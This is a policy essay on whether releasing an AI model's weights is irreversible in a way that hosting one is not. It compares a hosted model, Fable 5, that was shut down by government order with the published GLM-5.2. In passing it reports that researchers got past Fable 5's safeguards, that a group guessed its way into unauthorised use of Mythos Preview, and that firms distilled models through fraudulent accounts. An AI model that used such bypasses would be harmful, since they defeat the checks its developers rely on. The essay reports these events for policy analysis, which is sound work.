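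After that, an order like the one to Anthropic could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2. China's government could have made Z.ai close its own service and delete its pages, and the American government could have put pressure on Hugging Face and American hosts, but neither could have deleted the copies on private disks. At one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection, the download takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes. If Z.ai had received an order at the moment of publication and taken as long to comply as Anthropic did, anyone who had promptly started downloading at that speed would have finished more than an hour before Z.ai complied.

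Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 also differ in ability, country of origin and price, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of publication. Comparing GLM-5.2 before and after publication does isolate it. From 13 to 16 June, Z.ai could have ended all use of the model by switching off its servers. After publication it no longer could, even though the model was no more capable than before.

### Three candidates for a difference in kind

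One possible difference in kind is that nobody has the power to end the model's use after publication. Z.ai could have ended it while it alone had the weights, but once they were published, every holder would have had to agree, including people whom nobody could identify.

Once somebody whom no one can find or compel has a copy of the weights, getting everybody else to agree to delete theirs is no longer enough. A sceptic could call this a difference of degree, since each additional holder is one more party that has to agree. But a government can work through a list of a hundred organisations as well as a list of ten, and it can't do that with a holder it can't identify or compel. It may be hard to say exactly when the weights reach such a holder, but the situations before and after are still different.

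Most other decisions about AI leave somebody able to stop what was started. A hospital that lets a model write its discharge letters can go back to having doctors write them. A company that lets a model send emails without approval can start requiring approval again. Either change might be expensive, especially after the staff who used to do the work have left, but the hospital or company can still make it.

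The second candidate is that partial reversal is worth little. Recalling most copies of a model may leave most of the danger in place, whereas removing most of the excess carbon dioxide would do a great deal of good. A simple formula shows why this is a difference of degree. Suppose that removing a share *r* of something leaves

remaining harm = (1 − *r*)^*k*

as a fraction of the original harm, where *k* is between 0 and 1. If *k* is 1, harm falls in proportion to the amount removed. The closer *k* is to 0, the less a partial removal achieves:

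| Value of *k* | Harm remaining after removing 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 98% |

Carbon dioxide is near the top of this table and a published model is usually further down, but no row marks the start of a new category. The right row also depends on the harm. Taking a model off the main hubs may prevent much casual misuse but hardly any weapon design, so the same model could belong in two rows. Other things, such as leaked passwords, resemble weights in this respect, since a bank gains little if nine of the ten thieves who have its password forget it.

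The third candidate for a difference in kind is that no finite payment can guarantee full reversal of a release. A government could offer $1,000 for each deleted copy of GLM-5.2, but people would make extra copies in order to delete them, and nobody could check whether a seller had kept one. Such an offer might conceivably succeed by luck, and a larger one would persuade more people, but no amount would make success certain. Ending the use of a hosted model, by contrast, has a definite cost, roughly the lost sales plus any compensation to customers.

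This contrast disappears if "full reversal" includes everything people did with the model. Anthropic could not have paid to take back the code that customers obtained from Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, and no company can pay to bring a victim back to life. The third candidate therefore marks a difference in kind only if "full reversal" means ending the model's availability. In that case it adds little to the first, because a company cannot buy a recall that nobody is able to carry out.

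### What a hosted model leaves behind

Fable 5 was publicly available for only three days before the shutdown, but its customers kept what it had written for them. Competitors had also seen what it could do, and that knowledge can be valuable by itself, because a company is more willing to spend money on a goal that somebody else has already reached.

Security expert Bruce Schneier's essay *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, published on Schneier on Security, describes how developers hurried to build better harnesses after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Harnesses are ordinary programs that direct AI models and give them tools such as web search. By Schneier's account, the developers largely succeeded. A company in Prague reproduced the few hacking abilities that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller and cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness.

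*Model Panic*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours open models, adds that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results by running older open models on the same code that Mythos Preview had searched. This comparison probably overstates the older models' ability, since it is easier to search code known to contain serious flaws than code that may contain none. The results still support R Street's main point that restricting access to one model does not restrict the capability.

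The order against Fable 5 may have had the same weakness. In Anthropic's tests, every model the company tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the government ended the use of Fable 5 while other models still had the ability that worried it.

A hosted model can also be used to train a rival that remains after the hosted model is withdrawn. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might generate in a few weeks, so individual accounts may not have looked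 unusual.

In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory alleges, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of output from the hosted models GPT-5.5, made by OpenAI, and Claude Opus, made by Anthropic. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. The timing is consistent with Z.ai having used the output for GLM-5.2, but does not establish that it did.

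If Z.ai did, two hosted models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, helped create an open one that nobody can recall, and switching them off would not remove it. This is the most serious objection to drawing a sharp line between hosting and publication. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House said such copying lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

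Still, several people have to act before a hosted model turns into a public copy. Someone distilling it has to collect its answers, train a new model on them and decide to publish the result. The host may notice the collection and close the accounts. At each step somebody could stop or choose differently, even if the original developer could not make them. Once a model is published, someone only has to download it. Hosting makes irreversible spread likelier and sooner, to a degree that depends on how well the host guards its service, but it does not by itself put the model beyond recall.

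### Methods, theft, private sales and deletion

Publication of weights is not the only event that can leave nobody in control:

| Decision or event | Who could end all use afterwards | Could money buy a full recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting a model | The developer | Yes, for the cost of the lost business |
| Publishing the weights | Nobody | No |
| Publishing a training method | Nobody | No |
| Selling the weights to one buyer | The developer and the buyer together | Probably, if the buyer lets someone check |
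| Losing the weights to a thief who keeps them secret | The developer and the thief together | Possibly, but the thief could keep a copy |
| Deleting the only copy | Use has already ended | It could buy a similar model but not the same one |

A training method is at least as hard to recall as a file, because people can remember it. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), noted that governments have generally failed to limit software exports, such as strong encryption in the 1990s. By the first candidate, therefore, publishing a method is the same kind of act as publishing weights.

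They differ greatly in how much work they leave to others. Z.ai has published a technical report on GLM-5, an earlier version of GLM-5.2, and a program that it uses in training. Its GitHub page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, states that GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights at a time and that its main training run covered 28.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active weight and token:

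6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

If a data-centre chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, the chips for the initial training run would cost about $14 million. Collecting the data, running experiments and training the model further would cost extra. Someone who has the weights avoids all of these costs. Anyone who says that publishing weights is different in kind must say the same of publishing a research paper, even though the paper may be much less dangerous.

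Theft can have the same result as publication. The clearest confirmed cases involve smaller or older models. In November 2022, for example, the company behind the image generator NovelAI sent Google copyright notices about leaked model files. The Hugging Face post *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* reproduces the notices.

In several break-ins in 2026, hackers stole material related to important AI models but, as far as is publicly known, not the weights themselves. They took 450 repositories of source code and training data from the French developer Mistral (OECD, *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, 2026). Other hackers stole datasets and "other AI-related data" from Fireworks, which provides AI systems to businesses (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). Victims do not always know or disclose everything they have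 lost, so these accounts do not rule out the theft of a leading model's weights.

Stealing access to a model is less permanent than stealing its weights. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a small group in a private online chat had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's habits. The group was still using the model when the story appeared, but it was on servers Anthropic controlled, so the company could cut the intruders off once it found them.

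A developer that keeps its weights private still accepts some chance of an irreversible release, because the weights could be stolen. If the chance of theft is 2% each year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Publishing the weights raises the chance of irreversible release to 100%. This difference in probability is one of degree, and it may be all that matters for an expected-value calculation, but weights that can't be recalled still differ in kind from weights that remain private.

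A sale to one buyer leaves two organisations in control, which is manageable if both are careful. Mistral gave an early model to a few selected customers, and in January 2024 an employee of one of them posted a compressed copy online. Mistral could then no longer end the model's use, but this apparently did not concern the company much. VentureBeat reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the person who posted the copy "might consider attribution", rather than demanding its removal. Mensch called the model old, and Mistral was already working on better ones.

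Deleting the only copy of a model is also irreversible, but it prevents anyone from using the model again. A second training run would almost certainly produce different weights, so a researcher could not repeat an old experiment exactly. Most customers would accept a new model that did the same job, and they can buy one. Deletion is therefore irreversible but leaves no danger behind. Publication differs because other people can keep using the model after everyone responsible for it wants them to stop.

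### Borderline cases

Suppose a developer shares its weights with a hundred vetted researchers and keeps a list of their names. If all of them have kept the files private, a recall is still possible, because the developer can ask each one to delete them. The same was true of LLaMA until a recipient leaked it.

But the developer may not know when it has lost this ability. If one researcher quietly gives the files to a friend, the list is incomplete, and the developer could believe for years that it was still in control. A cautious developer would therefore plan for the possibility that the weights have already leaked, even though it has not published them.

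If a model with public weights needed 10,000 specialised chips to run, and only eight companies and governments had that many, they could end its use by agreeing never to run it, even though anyone could keep the file. Existing open models need far less hardware. Dell's page for *GLM-5.2-FP8*, a compressed version of GLM-5.2, lists three server configurations that can run it, and many universities and medium-sized companies could buy one of these servers.

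An agreement among the eight would also weaken with time. If better chips and software halved the number of chips needed every two years, the model would need only about ten after 20 years. Publishing such a model therefore resembles an ordinary release with a delay. Even if the eight owners agreed to delete every copy while only they could use it, a hobbyist with a large disk could keep a copy until it became usable.

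The last case is a model weaker than those already public. If a company published an equivalent of the first LLaMA today, nobody could recall it, just as nobody can recall GLM-5.2, but its marginal risk would be close to zero. A government that banned every release that cannot be recalled would block thousands of harmless models, including classroom exercises, and would leave alone a dangerous hosted model with hundreds of millions of users. The difference in kind is therefore a reason to assess a model's danger before publication, when the assessment can still change the decision, but it does not establish whether the model is dangerous.

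### The case for kind

People who believe release differs in kind can point to the evening of 12 June. The government wrote to Anthropic, which, whatever the letter's merits, was able to do what it required and did so before midnight. Victims, courts, customers and employees can also make demands of a company that hosts a model. They can make the same demands after a release, but nobody can meet them.

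Being unable to recall a model matters most when its developer has made a mistake. Anthropic launched Fable 5 after testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within days. Anthropic could fix the fault for all users at once. A developer that publishes weights has to be right at release, when it has less experience with the model than it will at any later point.

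One reply is that the power to stop a model is worth little if its holder won't use it. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A company may also find a model harder to withdraw as customers come to depend on it. Few businesses can have built much on Fable 5 three days after its launch, but after three years a sudden shutdown might stop factories and delay operations. These are good reasons to doubt that hosts will always act in time, but they concern how disruptive or unwelcome a shutdown would be. The company that released GLM-5.2 could not withdraw it even if it wanted to.

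Another reply is that the difference is real but not bad. R Street argues that the shutdown revealed a government "kill switch" and that foreign customers learned from it not to rely on American models. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "cartoonish". If the alarm was as unfounded as Anthropic believed, hundreds of millions of people lost a useful tool for over two weeks with little benefit. Nobody can do that to the users of an open model. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in that July, it could run GLM-5.2 without any company's permission. Someone who fears abuse of power more than misuse by criminals could agree that publication leaves nobody in control and see that as an advantage.

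### The case for degree

Schneier expects other leading models to be no more than a few months behind Fable 5, and open models less than a year behind. He concludes that a ban can only delay the problem. On this view, publishing weights speeds up a spread that would happen anyway, and the proper comparison is between a capability spreading in June and the same capability spreading the following spring. Papers, products and employees who change jobs also spread knowledge, at different speeds.

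People who hold this view also point out that, after publication, a person still has to find the model, pay for hardware and know what to ask. Takedowns and checks by hosting companies can make each of these harder. On this view, publication and hosted access are two points on one scale of how many people can do something harmful, how soon and at what cost.

This describes well how capabilities move through an industry, but it is less useful to someone deciding about a single model. "Others will publish within a year" is a prediction about choices other people have not yet made. If each developer relies on it, their combined releases will make it true. Schneier himself thinks the delay could be useful if people used the time to decide together what to do, although he doubts they have any way to do so.

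Obstacles such as takedowns help more against common fraud than against weapon design. It is reasonable to think of publication as an extreme form of wide access when the concern is fraud, but with a deadly virus, it matters more that nobody can stop the one person who gets past the obstacles.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Those who see a difference of degree usually have in mind a capability, such as finding software flaws, which no single company controls whether or not it publishes its weights. Those who see a difference in kind have in mind a particular model, and for that model the change on 16 June was abrupt. The particular model matters more when no other available model can do the same thing, because controlling it then means controlling the capability, at least for a while. The distinction is therefore most important for the first model to reach a dangerous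 ability and hardly matters once many models have it.

### Which sense of irreversibility, and where carbon dioxide falls

If "irreversible" means that nobody can recall the thing, publishing weights differs in kind from hosting a model, but so do leaks and the publication of methods. If it means that nobody can regain control over what the thing does, publishing weights differs only in degree, since the owners of large machines can still refuse to run the biggest models. If it means that nobody can repair the harm, publication is not special, because a death caused with the help of Fable 5 would be as permanent as one caused with the help of GLM-5.2.

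If the test is whether a release can be undone by paying, carbon dioxide differs from model weights. An emitter can pay to have an equal amount of the gas removed without anyone else having to give up their share, whereas recalling weights would require the cooperation of everyone with a copy. By this test, carbon dioxide differs only in degree from a shorter-lived gas such as methane.

The result changes if the test is whether anyone can reverse the release now. Newer removal methods still operate at too small a scale for any government to recall even one large country's annual emissions. For now, then, nobody can reverse either a large emission or the publication of a model. More machines, cheaper energy and a few centuries of effort could make it possible to remove the carbon dioxide, but they would not help anyone find every copy of GLM-5.2.
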